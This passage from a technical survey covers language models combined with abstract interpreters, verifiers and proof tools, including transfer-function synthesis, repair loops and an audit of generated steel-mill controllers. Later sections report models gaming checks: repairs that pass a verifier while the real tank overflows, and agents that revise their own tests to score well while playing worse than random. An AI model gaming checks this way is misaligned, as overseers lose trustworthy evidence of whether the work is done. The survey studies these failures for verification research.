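Wu and colleagues also compared their analyzer with the official Rust compiler on 510 test programs, and the two agreed on 499. Their analyzer rejected four programs that the compiler accepted. It accepted seven that the compiler rejected, mostly because the compiler has stricter rules for function signatures. These seven disagreements do not by themselves show that the "safe" verdicts were false, because the theorem concerns invalid memory accesses. The theorem applies to a core language without closures,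 traits or unsafe code, and assumes that other checks, such as type checking, have already succeeded.

Models have been similarly quick with compilers. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, had Claude Code prove that one stage of a compiler preserves the meaning of programs. The proof took about 96 hours and 7,800 lines, while experts had spent several months on the similar proof that served as its template. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how coding agents ported a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks. If a verified analyzer with octagons or polyhedra for part of Python can now be built in weeks, the effort involved is no longer a good reason to rely on an unverified one. This is an extrapolation, since none of these projects built such an analyzer.

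### Can a language model replace the analyzer?

A simpler idea is to give a language model the program and ask it for the reachable states. Mitchell, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can LLMs Formally Reason as Abstract Interpreters for Program Analysis?*, using 22 C programs from the 2019 Software Verification Competition (SV-COMP). They translated the programs into a small language, numbered each place in the code, and asked for the range of every variable at each one.

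Their running example reads a number a, sets it to 0 if it is above 6, and then repeatedly adds 1 while a < 6. With the compositional strategy, the model goes through the program statement by statement. It should get a ≤ 6 before the loop, which the loop preserves, and conclude that a = 6 after it. With the equation strategy, the model first writes an equation for each place, like the earlier ones for the tank program. It then solves the equations using a list of places whose ranges may still change.

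A separate verifier, UAutomizer, checked whether the resulting ranges were sound, meaning they contained all possible values. The table shows how many of the 22 programs had only sound ranges.

| Model | Compositional | Equations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 20 | 15 |
| GPT-4o | 13 | 8 |
| QwQ 32B Preview | 10 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 Nemotron 70B | 7 | 6 |

These scores measure soundness only. A model that answered "any value" everywhere would get full marks without proving anything useful.

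The models usually wrote correct equations but had trouble solving them. They often kept adding program points to the worklist after the ranges had stopped changing, until the answer broke off. They also forgot operations. GPT-4o left out widening in one long iteration. Gemini applied the condition i ≤ 9 to the range [0, 0] and got [0, 9], which is sound but too wide. Sometimes a model gave a final range that didn't follow from its own steps.

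Mitchell and colleagues tested two reasoning models, o1 and DeepSeek-R1, on four programs with nested loops. Both models got every range right on three programs. The fourth has six nested loops and 33 places to analyze. DeepSeek-R1 got 31 of these right with the equation strategy but only 8 with the compositional one, and o1 never got more than 10.

All these models date from 2024 or early 2025. We don't know of a repeat with current models, which would probably score far higher. Even a perfect score on 22 programs wouldn't prove that the next answer is sound, and an unsound range looks just like a sound one, so someone would still have to check each answer. For an inductive invariant, the one-pass check described earlier is enough, so there is little reason to trust the model's own reasoning. In *Quokka* (2025), models propose loop invariants, and a verifier checks each one before relying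 on it. *Quokka* also points out that correct invariants are easy to produce, since any statement that is always true will do, but that only strong ones speed up a proof.

*Agentic Interpretation* (2026) gives examples of questions that no verifier can settle with reasonable effort, such as whether an external parser is safe. A model's judgement may be the best evidence available for such questions, but a report should list it as an assumption and not as part of the proof.

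### Letting a model write the transfer functions

A model can also write part of the analyzer if something else proves that part sound. *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters* (Gu, Singh and Singh, 2025) does this for neural-network verification, where the "program" is a trained network and the analysis computes a set containing every output for a given set of inputs. The transfer functions describe the network's activation functions, such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Gu and colleagues chose this setting partly because it is easier than analyzing ordinary programs, whose polyhedra are often unbounded.

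The published version, by Gu, Singh and Singh (2026), in *SAIL*, works in rounds:

1. A language model proposes several transfer functions in a small mathematical language.
2. A checker looks for syntax and type errors, and a second model tries to repair them.
3. A constraint solver tries to prove each candidate sound for every possible abstract input. The system accepts the first candidate that passes.
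4. If none passes, the system measures how wrong each one is and gives the best candidate back to the model, with a counterexample.

Suppose the model proposes a function for ReLU that returns the output range [0, 1] for every input range. If the input range is [1, 3], ReLU maps 3 to 3, which is 2 above the proposed limit. The system estimates the size of such errors from samples and uses the estimate as a score to guide the search, but a candidate with a good score must still be proved sound. If no candidate is proved sound within the allowed attempts, the system uses a function already known to be sound, such as one that returns "any value".

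Gu and colleagues asked GPT-5, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4 for a sound transfer function for HardSigmoid, an activation function for which nobody had published one in the chosen domain. In the best of several runs, all four models succeeded, though Llama and Claude needed many rounds of feedback while GPT-5 needed no counterexamples. For all the functions tested, the search took between a few seconds and a few hours, compared with weeks or months for an expert.

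Precision here is the share of correctly classified images that the analysis could prove robust against small changes. Where experts had already written a transfer function, GPT-5's version was equivalent and gave the same results, such as 92.3 percent on one network. For new functions, the share ranged from 100 percent for HardSigmoid to 11.5 percent for HardSwish on one network. A low share means that the analysis could not prove many of the images robust, not that it produced false proofs.

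The same arrangement would also work for ordinary programs when a translator lacks a rule for a library function. A model could propose facts like the earlier one about `min`, and a solver could confirm them for all inputs. Solvers can also search for candidates without a language model, as *Synthesizing Abstract Transformers for Reduced-Product Domains* (2024) shows, but they need a suitable language that defines those candidates.

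The guarantee depends on the solver step, but Gu and colleagues' solver can't handle exponentials or similar operations, so they checked functions that involve these by hand. One was GELU, an activation function common in language models. The paper describes GELU as monotonic, meaning that it never decreases, and therefore computes the output range from the two ends of the input range. But GELU falls before it rises, with a minimum of about −0.17 near x = −0.75. For inputs between −3 and 1, the two ends give the range [−0.004, 0.841], which excludes GELU(−1), about −0.159. The transfer function certified between 94 and 100 percent of images under GELU, depending on the network. If the code follows the paper's description, the transfer function is unsound, and some of those images may not have been proved robust.

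## Using the analyzer while the program is being generated

A model can revise a rejected program in seconds, so the analyzer can take part in the writing instead of waiting for a finished program. The usual arrangement is a loop:

1. Someone other than the model fixes the assumptions and the unsafe region.
2. The model proposes a program.
3. The analyzer examines the program. If it proves the program safe, the loop ends.
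4. Otherwise, the model receives a report about the alarm and revises the program, and the analyzer runs again.
5. After a set number of attempts, the loop ends without a program, and a person takes over.

EVIDENT, the system in which a model writes harnesses for Eva, uses a narrower loop. The model revises a harness that doesn't compile or fails a check, but once a harness passes, Eva's result is final and alarms don't go back to the model. Li and colleagues also let the model report that it can't find a valid repair, which gives it an alternative to dodging the checks. Eva runs first at low precision and, if that run finishes, again at high precision. A loop that generates programs could stop after the low-precision run if it proves safety, because extra precision can't overturn a sound proof.

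Most of the benefit comes from the first few repair attempts. *Is Three the Magic Number?* (Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues, 2026) tested three inexpensive models in several coding tools, with up to ten repairs allowed. In the simplest setup, the number of completed tasks rose by an average of 267 percent with the first repair, 92 percent with the second, 12 percent with the third and 2 percent with the sixth. These tools relied mainly on compilers and tests, so the best limit for an abstract interpreter may differ. In the eBPF repair tasks described earlier, Zheng and colleagues found that a single retry raised the number of programs Qwen3.6 27B repaired from 22 to 30 of 75 with the raw log, and from 38 to 44 with the bpfix diagnosis.

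A low limit on the number of drafts also makes it less likely that a bug in the analyzer causes an unsafe program to be accepted. Suppose an analyzer wrongly accepts one unsafe program in 1,000, and its errors are independent. If a model submits up to 100 drafts and all of them are unsafe, the loop will accept and return one with probability 1 − 0.999^100, or about 9.5 percent.

*Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (Lunghi, Djire and colleagues, 2026) runs a security checker after each new line of Python the model writes. In one version, when the checker raises an alert, the system deletes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the prompt, and has the model continue. This used 0.9 to 1.7 times as many output tokens as unguided generation with the strongest model tested, while methods that repeatedly rewrite the whole program used up to 24.1 times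 as many.

*AGDecode* (2026) goes further and restricts the choice of each token. A model writing C may use a variable as a divisor only where the system can establish that the variable isn't zero. Numerical domains are harder to use in this way. *ChopChop* (Nagy et al., 2025) explains that assigning abstract values to whole families of unfinished programs becomes harder when there are infinitely many values. Loops are also difficult, because an invariant that holds for the first half of the loop body may fail once the model writes the second half. For example, the tank program satisfies r + t = 10 until the flush rule is added.

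### What the report should contain

A useful report names the constraint that failed, the abstract state at that point and, if there is one, an execution that violates the constraint. For the tank program with intervals, it could look like this:

```
not proved:      t <= 10 after the pump rule
known before:    r >= 1, t >= 0
would suffice:   t <= 9 before the pump rule
failing run:     none found
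```

If the program contains the flush rule, the last line would instead list the commands that make the tank overflow.

*Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how vague feedback can lead a model to make its invariants worse. A loop runs m times, adding 1 to a or subtracting 1 from it each time, and the task is to prove that a ends between −m and m. The model proposed correct invariants but omitted the upper limit on the loop counter, j ≤ m + 1. When told only that its invariants were insufficient, it replaced a good one with −m ≤ a ≤ m, which isn't inductive because an iteration that starts with a = m could raise a to m + 1.

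The tool LORIS asks the model to explain its proof, has a model translate the explanation into logical formulas, and checks each formula with a solver. Here the solver rejected the model's step from j > m to j = m + 1. After LORIS identified the faulty step, the model added the missing limit. With GPT-4.1, LORIS solved 445 of 460 C programs, though the model wrote only the invariants, not the programs.

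Evidence on whether counterexamples help a model is mixed. Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*, gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 65 questions about what a dialysis machine must do in a given situation, and checked the answers with a constraint solver. The model got 55.4 percent right without feedback, 80.0 percent when it saw which requirements it had violated, and 98.5 percent when it also saw a counterexample. But in *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), a study of code repair, adding counterexamples to a written diagnosis lowered the score in nine of twelve settings and raised it by at most 1.6 points in the other three. One reason may be that many reviews contained no counterexample. With one of the two reviewing models, only 27.4 percent of reviews included one.

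*Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop* (2026) gives some support to the "would suffice" claim. In a text-based game, a model repaired its failed commands much better when the feedback included the observed command and the commands allowed at that point, along with the location of the failure. Giving the location alone was not enough.

### Counterexamples make the search faster

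Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, measured how much counterexamples reduce the number of verifier calls in a setting small enough to check completely. Each program is a tree of seven logic gates with eight inputs, and each gate can be AND, OR or XOR, which gives 3^7 = 2,187 programs. A verifier compares a candidate with the desired behaviour on all 256 inputs and returns the first input where they differ as a counterexample. Trying the candidates in a fixed order took 1,094 verifier calls on average. Skipping every candidate that contradicted an earlier counterexample reduced this to 10.42, although checking candidates against earlier counterexamples also takes some computation.

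Both searches found a correct program for the same 2,187 targets. When Lu allowed changes only to the four gates nearest the inputs, 81 targets were possible, and feedback could not increase that number. The search used no language model, but the limit applies to any generator. Similarly, better reports can help a model find a program that an interval analyzer accepts, but the analyzer will still reject the original tank program.

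Skipping candidates is safe in Lu's experiment because each counterexample is a real input on which the program gave the wrong answer. An abstract interpreter, however, may raise an alarm about a state the program never reaches. If a search treated (10, 10) as a real failure of the tank program, it would discard a correct program. The analyzer's report therefore has to distinguish states the analysis can't rule out from states a real run has reached.

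### How the analyzer shapes the program

One way to get the tank program accepted is to use octagons. Another is to follow the hint in the report and add a condition to the pump rule:

```
    if command == "pump" and r >= 1 and t <= 9:
```

Intervals are now enough to prove t ≤ 10. With the thresholds 0 and 10, widening raises the range of t from [0, 1] to [0, 10]. In the next round, the pump applies only to t in [0, 9] and produces [1, 10], while the return rule produces [0, 9], so the range [0, 10] is stable. The analyzer finds no upper bound on r, but the proof doesn't need one. The property t ≤ 10 is now inductive on its own, because the state (5, 10) no longer leads to (4, 11).

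The guard is redundant, because r + t = 10 in every reachable state, so r ≥ 1 already implies t ≤ 9. But it makes the proof less dependent on the assumptions. If rain fell into the reservoir, the original program could overflow the tank, and the guard would prevent that.

If a generation loop keeps only the programs that the analyzer accepts, its output will shift towards code that is easier to analyze, with explicit bounds checks and simple loops. We don't know of a study that measures this shift in generated code, but programmers who write for the eBPF verifier have made similar changes. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* classifies 72 commits that contain workarounds for the verifier. In 27, programmers split up or simplified a program that was too complex for the verifier. In 22, they rewrote source code so that the compiler would produce instructions the verifier could analyze,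 and in 15 they made other changes to help the verifier analyze the code. The developers of one caching system had to split it into seven programs, although its design needed only two.

A model can make such changes easily, though people still have to read the result. The loop also discards some good programs. With an interval analyzer and a limit of four attempts, the original tank program counts as a failure unless the model adds the guard within those attempts.

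### Verified exploration in reinforcement learning

Anderson, Verma and colleagues were already running an analyzer inside a training loop in 2020, in *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration*. In reinforcement learning, a policy chooses actions and improves by trial and error, which can be dangerous if it controls a real machine. The researchers therefore wanted every policy used during training to be provably safe. They couldn't verify neural networks directly, because the best available tools failed to verify even one network from their tasks within half an hour.

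Their system, REVEL, puts the network inside a small program:

if every state that f(s) can lead to is in φ, do f(s); otherwise do g(s)

Here s is the current state, f is the network, and g is a simpler backup policy called a shield. The set φ contains no unsafe states and is an inductive invariant for the shield. The system therefore stays in φ whichever policy acts, so training can change the network without requiring a new proof.

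REVEL regularly replaces the shield with a better one that imitates the current policy. A shield divides the states into regions and uses a linear formula in each. To improve a formula safely, REVEL draws a box around its coefficients and shrinks the box until interval analysis proves that every formula in it is safe. It then adjusts the coefficients within the box to bring the formula's behaviour closer to the policy's.

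Anderson and colleagues compared REVEL with other methods on ten simulated control tasks. Two standard learning algorithms, DDPG and CPO, each entered unsafe states during training on eight of the tasks, although CPO takes safety into account. On a pendulum task, CPO averaged 9,906 violations per run. REVEL performed about as well as DDPG or better on seven tasks, and on four it outperformed a version of itself with a fixed shield. On eight tasks, REVEL spent 74 to 97 percent of its training time on the shields.

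The guarantee relies on a hand-built model of each environment's worst-case behavior and covers only a limited time. People also had to write the first shield.

Some similar systems now use a language model in place of the network. The robot experiments described earlier check each plan from GPT-4o and fall back on the previous safe plan if necessary. Another approach makes the verifier's result part of the reward, as in the training with fixed specifications described earlier. This teaches the model to write whatever passes the verifier, whereas the check in REVEL only limits what the network may do.

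### One abstract run for many programs

REVEL's interval analysis covers a whole box of controllers at once. *Optimal Program Synthesis via Abstract Interpretation* (Mell, Zdancewic and Bastani, 2024) uses the same idea to search for the program that best fits a set of examples. One of its tasks is to recognize from video when one mouse is sniffing another. Suppose the mice are 101 units apart in a frame labelled "not sniffing" and 65 apart in a frame labelled "sniffing". The program answers "sniffing" if the distance is at most θ, and the search has to choose θ between 0 and 100.

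Instead of trying values one by one, the analyzer runs the program with a range for θ:

| Range of θ | First frame | Second frame | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 50] | right | wrong | 1/2 |
| [50, 100] | right | unknown | 1/2 to 1 |
| [50, 75] | right | unknown | 1/2 to 1 |
| [75, 100] | right | right | 1 |

The first run shows that no θ up to 50 can give accuracy above 1/2. The search therefore splits the upper half, finds that every value from 75 to 100 gives perfect accuracy, and stops. It always explores the range with the highest possible accuracy first, so if it returns a program, no other program in the search space fits the examples better.

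Suppose the guard on the pump is t ≤ k, and the generator still has to choose a whole number k. One interval analysis with k in [0, 9] finds t ≤ 10 and proves all ten programs safe. With k in [10, 20], the analyzer raises an alarm, but the alarm does not justify discarding those programs, which are all safe because r ≥ 1 already stops the pump in time.

The analyzer can discard programs only if it is given a state that they should reach. If the tank must be able to hold ten litres at some point, every k in [0, 8] is too low, because the analysis finds t ≤ 9 for that range. One run therefore rules out nine programs. Because the analysis over-approximates the reachable states, it can sometimes prove that a program never reaches a required state, but it can't prove that a program does reach one.

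### Passing the check without doing the job

The analyzer also accepts the guard t ≤ 4, which leaves the tank half empty, and it accepts the program with the pump rule deleted. If the flush command opens a valve that lets five litres into the tank, the model could respond to the alarm with a more dangerous repair, `t = min(t + 5, 10)`. The analyzer then returns "safe" because the variable t never exceeds 10, but the valve still lets in five litres and the real tank overflows.

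The eBPF repair tasks show how common such failures can be. When Qwen3.6 27B was given the raw log, the verifier accepted 53 of its 75 repairs, but 31 of those failed tests of the program's behaviour. When it was given the bpfix diagnosis, 26 of the 64 accepted repairs failed the tests. These failures include both ordinary mistakes and evasions, which the figures don't separate.

Models may also follow an alert when they should ignore it. In one of Lunghi and colleagues' benchmarks, a server had to accept connections from outside its container, and the security checker flagged the line that allowed this. Although the models were prompted to prioritize the task, they removed the required setting in 79 of 83 cases, which made the server unreachable.

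On another benchmark, feedback from the checkers significantly raised the share of working programs without alerts in all 12 comparisons. But a separate language model used as a judge found a significant increase in programs that were both working and secure in only 2 of them. The checkers look for suspicious patterns in the code, so removing a pattern can silence an alert without removing the weakness. By contrast, if a sound analyzer accepts a program, the stated property holds under the assumptions. Such an analyzer would still not have prevented the unreachable server, because a program can satisfy a safety property by doing nothing.

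### When agents write their own tests

In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) had seven language models write programs that play five Atari games. Over ten rounds, each model could revise both its program and the tests used to score it. All 35 final programs, one for each model and game, scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on their own tests, but 15 played worse than random. GPT-5.5's Seaquest program got a perfect score on its own tests and zero points in the real evaluation.

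The real evaluation changed the games in ways hidden from the models, such as sometimes repeating an action, so some mismatch was to be expected. These changes don't fully explain why some programs did worse than random play.

The researchers then added an external audit. It runs the old and new programs on hidden games and keeps the old one if the new one is clearly worse. The model receives only the decision to accept or reject the change. On the game Breakout, the audit raised the average final score for all six models tested, for example from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini 3 Flash. Revealing the audit's scores to the models worsened the results for five of the six.

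Part of the benefit came simply from keeping the old program when a new one failed. In a smaller comparison with equal numbers of attempts, the average score was 7.7 without protection, 13.9 when the model's own tests determined whether to keep the old program, and 15.4 with the external audit. The audit can also be wrong. In one run, it accepted a change that raised the audit score from 12.7 to 14.2 but lowered the real score from 17.6 to 13.8.

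A sound analyzer doesn't have to be kept secret from the model, because a proof covers every execution, however many reports the model has seen. By contrast, a model can tune its program to a hidden set of games once it learns the scores. The model also can't make the analyzer's check easier by choosing convenient inputs, unless it writes the assumptions or the unsafe region. If it does, it is grading its own work, as Guo's agents did.

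The analyzer can't replace an audit of whether the program does its job. For the tank, such an audit could send ten pump commands and measure the water level. The measurement should come from a gauge or an independent simulation, because the program's own variable t would not show the overflow after a flush.

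## An audit of 174 generated controllers, and what other methods add

Few published studies apply a numerical analysis to a large set of generated programs. In one, *From Language Models to Control Policies*, Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro write Python controllers for a simulated steel mill and audited 174 of them.

A hot-rolling mill squeezes a heated slab between rollers in repeated passes until the slab reaches a target thickness. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to reduce the thickness (0 to 50 mm in steps of 0.1 mm), how long to wait (1 to 120 seconds) and one of seven rolling speeds. It reads ten numbers, including the slab's thickness and temperature, the force on the rollers and the size of the crystal grains in the steel. It also receives a mask, a list that marks which choices the equipment currently allows. The simulation ends when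 the slab reaches the target or after 25 passes, and ignores any reduction below 1 mm.

In each round of the search, the model proposed three strategies, picked one, wrote it as a Python function and received detailed results from eight simulated jobs. The best controller from 52 search runs scored 55.5 points on these jobs, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written one. The 174 audited controllers are the 18 from the run that produced the best one and 156 from a separate series of 15 runs.

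The audit begins with 29 checks of the code's structure, including ones for forbidden imports and unguarded divisions. A range analysis then computes an interval for every variable. Next, the solver Z3 tries to prove a list of specifications for all inputs within stated ranges, and randomized tests cover what Z3 can't handle. Each controller runs on 207 test inputs, 200 random and seven chosen by hand. The audit takes a median of 0.05 seconds per controller and at most 0.24, so it could check every draft in a generation loop.

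The table lists the 11 specifications and the number of controllers with each result.

| Specification | Proved | Refuted by Z3 | Left to tests | Failed tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Never roll the slab thinner than the target | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Never exceed the mill's limit per pass | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3. Never request a negative reduction | 174 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4. A thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction | 0 | 0 | 174 | 13 |
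| 5. Smaller grains never get a shorter wait | 98 | 0 | 76 | 0 |
| 6. A higher force never gets a higher speed | 45 | 2 | 127 | 0 |
| 7. The reduction depends on the thickness | 0 | 0 | 174 | 0 |
| 8. The wait depends on temperature or grain size | 0 | 0 | 174 | 26 |
| 9. The speed depends on force or temperature | 0 | 0 | 174 | 92 |
| 10. Equal inputs give equal outputs | – | – | – | 0 |
| 11. Small input changes cause no sudden jumps | 0 | 0 | 174 | 2 |

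Specifications 4 to 6 compare two runs, so Z3 works with two copies of the controller, as in the earlier dose calculator example. The 92 controllers that failed specification 9 kept the same rolling speed on all test inputs, whatever the force or temperature.

### What the three safety proofs cover

Let x be the slab's thickness, y the target, L the mill's limit per pass and h the requested reduction, all in millimetres. The mask allows a reduction only if

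h ≤ min(L, 0.7x, x − y)

Every allowed h therefore satisfies h ≤ L and h ≤ x − y. The mask has no entries for negative reductions, so h ≥ 0. This is essentially what Z3 proves, and the argument is the same for all 174 controllers because it concerns the mask, not the code that chooses h. The audit uses only testing to check that a controller stays within the mask.

This gap does no harm in the simulation because the evaluation software enforces the mask before every pass. A real mill with the same enforcement would satisfy specifications 1 to 3 whatever the controller requested. Without that enforcement, the only evidence that a controller never overshoots would be tests on 207 inputs.

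### The range analysis and a relation it cannot store

For 55 percent of the controllers, the range analysis could not confirm that the requested reduction stays within its allowed range of 0 to 500. The program represents the reduction in steps of 0.1 mm.

The analysis starts from a thickness in [5, 110] and a target in [5, 15]. Interval subtraction puts the remaining reduction, x − y, in

[5 − 15, 110 − 5] = [−10, 105]

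The negative values correspond to slabs already thinner than the target, which the random tests exclude by requiring x ≥ y.

A zone, which records differences between variables, could store this requirement as y − x ≤ 0. Siboni and colleagues did not use zones, so this calculation is not from their study. The bounds x ≤ 110 and y ≥ 5 give x − y ≤ 105, and the stored difference gives x − y ≥ 0, so the remaining reduction lies in [0, 105].

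The tighter range would be enough to verify some programs but not others. Suppose a controller requests the smaller of x − y and L, where L lies in [20, 50]. Intervals put the request in [−10, 50], which is −100 to 500 steps, so the check fails. The zone gives [0, 50], or 0 to 500 steps, so the check succeeds. If the controller requests x − y without the limit, the zone still allows 1,050 steps, and the check fails.

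We can't tell how many of the 55 percent would pass with zones. Siboni and colleagues do not attribute the warnings to the lost relation, and array operations are another likely cause. All the controllers derive their reduction from the mask, often through such operations, and an analyzer that can't model an operation can't bound its result.

The assumption x ≥ y also needs justification. It holds at the start because the slab is thicker than the target, and a pass with h ≤ x − y preserves it if the mill removes exactly h. The simulator's reductions are slightly inexact. One slab came out 5.400015 mm thick although every requested reduction was a multiple of 0.1 mm, so a proof would need a small tolerance.

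Zones can't prove h ≤ x − y for an individual controller because the constraint relates three variables, but polyhedra can store it. If the controller keeps the remaining reduction, x − y, in a separate variable d, the constraint becomes h ≤ d, which a zone can store. PREVAIL relies on the same change of variables when it uses offsets in place of raw memory addresses.

### A safe controller that stops working

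Siboni and colleagues also tested the controllers on 42 jobs outside the conditions of the search. The best controller failed to finish five of them. In one, it had to roll a slab from 100 mm to 2 mm, and it reached 5.400015 mm. The remaining 3.400015 mm was slightly more than the 3.4 mm that the mask allowed, so the controller skipped its finishing pass. Its ordinary formula then requested

5.400015 × (1 − e^−0.1) ≈ 0.51 mm

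which it rounded to 0.5 mm. The simulator ignored this because it was below 1 mm. The slab didn't change, so the controller made the same request until the passes ran out.

The controller never rolls the slab too thin, and none of the 11 specifications requires it to finish. Siboni and colleagues propose a specification that would have caught the stall: if at least 1 mm remains and the mask allows a 1 mm pass, the controller must request at least 1 mm. This turns part of a progress requirement into a condition on a single step, which Z3 or an abstract interpreter can check. It would not guarantee that the job finishes on time, because rolling from 100 mm to 2 mm at 1 mm per pass takes 98 passes, and the simulation allows 25.

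The 2 mm target lies outside the audited range of 5 to 15 mm, but a similar fault exists inside that range. With a target of 5 mm, the controller requests 2.0 mm at a thickness of 7.00 mm but only 0.7 mm at 7.05 mm. The simulator would ignore the 0.7 mm pass too. The two requests also violate specification 4. The 207 test inputs did not expose this violation, so the 13 failures in the table are a minimum.

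Running several controllers on each job in the simulator and keeping the best result helped more than the proofs did. A group of four controllers from the same search run failed on one of the 42 jobs, and a group from the other series completed all 42.

The specifications also leave out the force and torque that result from a pass. Across 81 other test jobs, the best controller exceeded the force and torque limits 13 times, compared with four for the hand-written one. The search penalized such passes but didn't forbid them.

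### Defects in the audit tool

When Siboni and colleagues ran the audit on all 174 controllers, they found five defects in the audit itself. Four caused false alarms or crashes. For example, the test program supplied masks one entry too short, which made 11 controllers appear to violate the safety specifications. Another error in the masks produced false alarms on 11 others.

The remaining defect produced false proofs because the Z3 translator kept a variable's old value whenever it could not translate an assignment. In the best controller, a helper function chooses the reduction from the mask. The translator could not translate that function, so Z3 treated the reduction as always 0. A constant never gets smaller as the slab gets thicker, so Z3 reported a proof of specification 4 for a controller that violates it. The tool had done this for 63 controllers and wrongly refuted the specification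 for 45.

When the corrected translator can't translate an assignment, it discards all earlier information about the variable, which is the safe default described earlier. Z3 now doesn't settle specification 4 for any of the 174 controllers, so the tests have to check it.

Siboni and colleagues also found that the formula for specification 5 compared a fixed expression with itself and did not include the controller, so Z3 proved the specification for every controller. With the correct formula, Z3 proves it for 98. Testing the formulas on controllers written to violate the specifications would have exposed both errors, because those controllers would have passed.

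### How the methods compare

The audit used several methods because each one stops at a different point.

| Method | Work left to a person or model | Cost | What success covers | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract interpretation | assumptions, unsafe region, choice of domain | seconds to hours | every execution under the assumptions | an alarm, possibly false |
| Solver on code without loops | the formula to prove | often under a second, sometimes weeks | every input that the formula allows | a counterexample, or no answer |
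| Bounded model checking | a harness and a bound on the number of steps | rises steeply with the bound | every execution up to the bound | a failing run, or no answer |
| Deductive proof | specification, invariants and proof | years of expert work, now much less with models | any property that the logic can express | an unfinished proof, often without a reason |
| Testing | test inputs and expected results | the time to run the program | only the runs tried | a failing run, or a missed bug |

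Bounded model checking uses a solver to check whether any sequence of inputs causes an error within a fixed number of steps. With the flush rule, the tank overflows after seven pump steps and one flush, so the check needs a bound of at least eight steps to find the exact commands that cause the overflow. The analyzer with octagons proves the original program safe for any number of steps.

A bounded checker is precise within its bound and doesn't need a domain that can represent r + t = 10. It can give a full proof for programs that always finish after a few steps, because the bound can cover the longest execution, but for a controller that runs for months it is mostly useful for finding bugs.

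People used to have to write harnesses by hand, which limited how much code such tools could cover. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* counts 725 hand-written harnesses for Kani, a bounded model checker for Rust, in the first year of a campaign to verify the language's standard library. The number of hand-written function contracts then levelled off around October 2025, when they covered only a small part of the library. Amazon's Kani team responded with a tool that generates harnesses automatically. People wrote most of the library's code. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* explains that the proofs cover a subset of undefined behaviours, such as out-of-bounds access and use of uninitialized memory.

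### Deductive proof at scale

In deductive proof, someone derives a theorem about the program step by step, and a proof checker checks every step. The theorem can cover almost any property, including that a sorting function returns its input in order, which no numerical domain can express. The obstacle was labour, as according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), the CompCert compiler took about three person-years, and the operating-system kernel seL4 took about 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof.

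Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents proofs that Claude wrote about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, in a collaboration with Theorem, a formal-methods company. The libraries belong to Google's OSS-Fuzz project, which tests them on large numbers of generated inputs. A small program called a fuzz test passes each input to the library.

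The proofs cover every input below 64 MB, whereas these fuzz tests can try only a tiny fraction of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that, at 239 entry points, the compiled program was proved to exit normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. The proofs apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux.

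The proofs, written for the proof assistant Rocq, total about 180 million lines, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof, or 33 per instruction. While writing the proofs, Claude also found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in the XML library libexpat.

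The guarantee has several limits:

- It covers the entry points in the fuzz tests. A program that calls other functions of a library, or calls the same ones in a different order, may reach code that the proofs don't cover.
- It concerns RISC-V machine code. Most desktop computers and phones run the libraries on other processors, from different machine code.
- It depends on the model of the processor and of Linux.
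- It doesn't require the output to be correct. A decompressor that returned the wrong file without crashing would satisfy the theorem.

OpenNET adds that Claude proved a stronger property for one program, namely that the Linux kernel's version of the compression library zlib follows its published standard.

Other recent projects cover more machines and properties. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete Linux program for x86, the processor family in most desktop computers. Like Anthropic's proofs, it covers the machine code. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the library behind the messaging app Signal, including that stealing today's keys doesn't expose earlier messages. Their agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines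 of specifications and processor semantics that people have to trust.

People wrote most of the code in these projects, but language models wrote the entire library described in Verified Garbage (2026). The library implements cryptographic algorithms in assembly language for six processor families. Proofs in Lean show that the code meets its specification and that its running time doesn't reveal secret data. This is direct evidence that deductive proof can work for generated programs, at least in a field where standards define the right answer unusually precisely.

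Software verified by deductive proof can still have bugs in its specification or in the unverified code around it. Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* reviews nine years of HACL*, a verified cryptographic library written by people. Its developers twice found errors in the specifications. More often, users found bugs in the unverified C code that connects the library to particular platforms. That code is about 1,800 lines long, compared with 245,000 lines of verified source.

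A test of a verified zlib program gave a similar result. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports 105 million test executions with no memory errors in the program's own code. The testing found two bugs outside the part the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses.

### What cheap proof changes for abstract interpretation

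False alarms matter less if a model can prove almost any true statement about a program. When an analyzer raises a false alarm because it can't store a relation, a model can try to prove the missing fact and a proof checker can check the proof. BCF already works this way for the eBPF verifier, with a solver in place of the model. Much of the effort that specialists once put into tailoring an analyzer to one family of programs could instead go into proving the few facts it misses.

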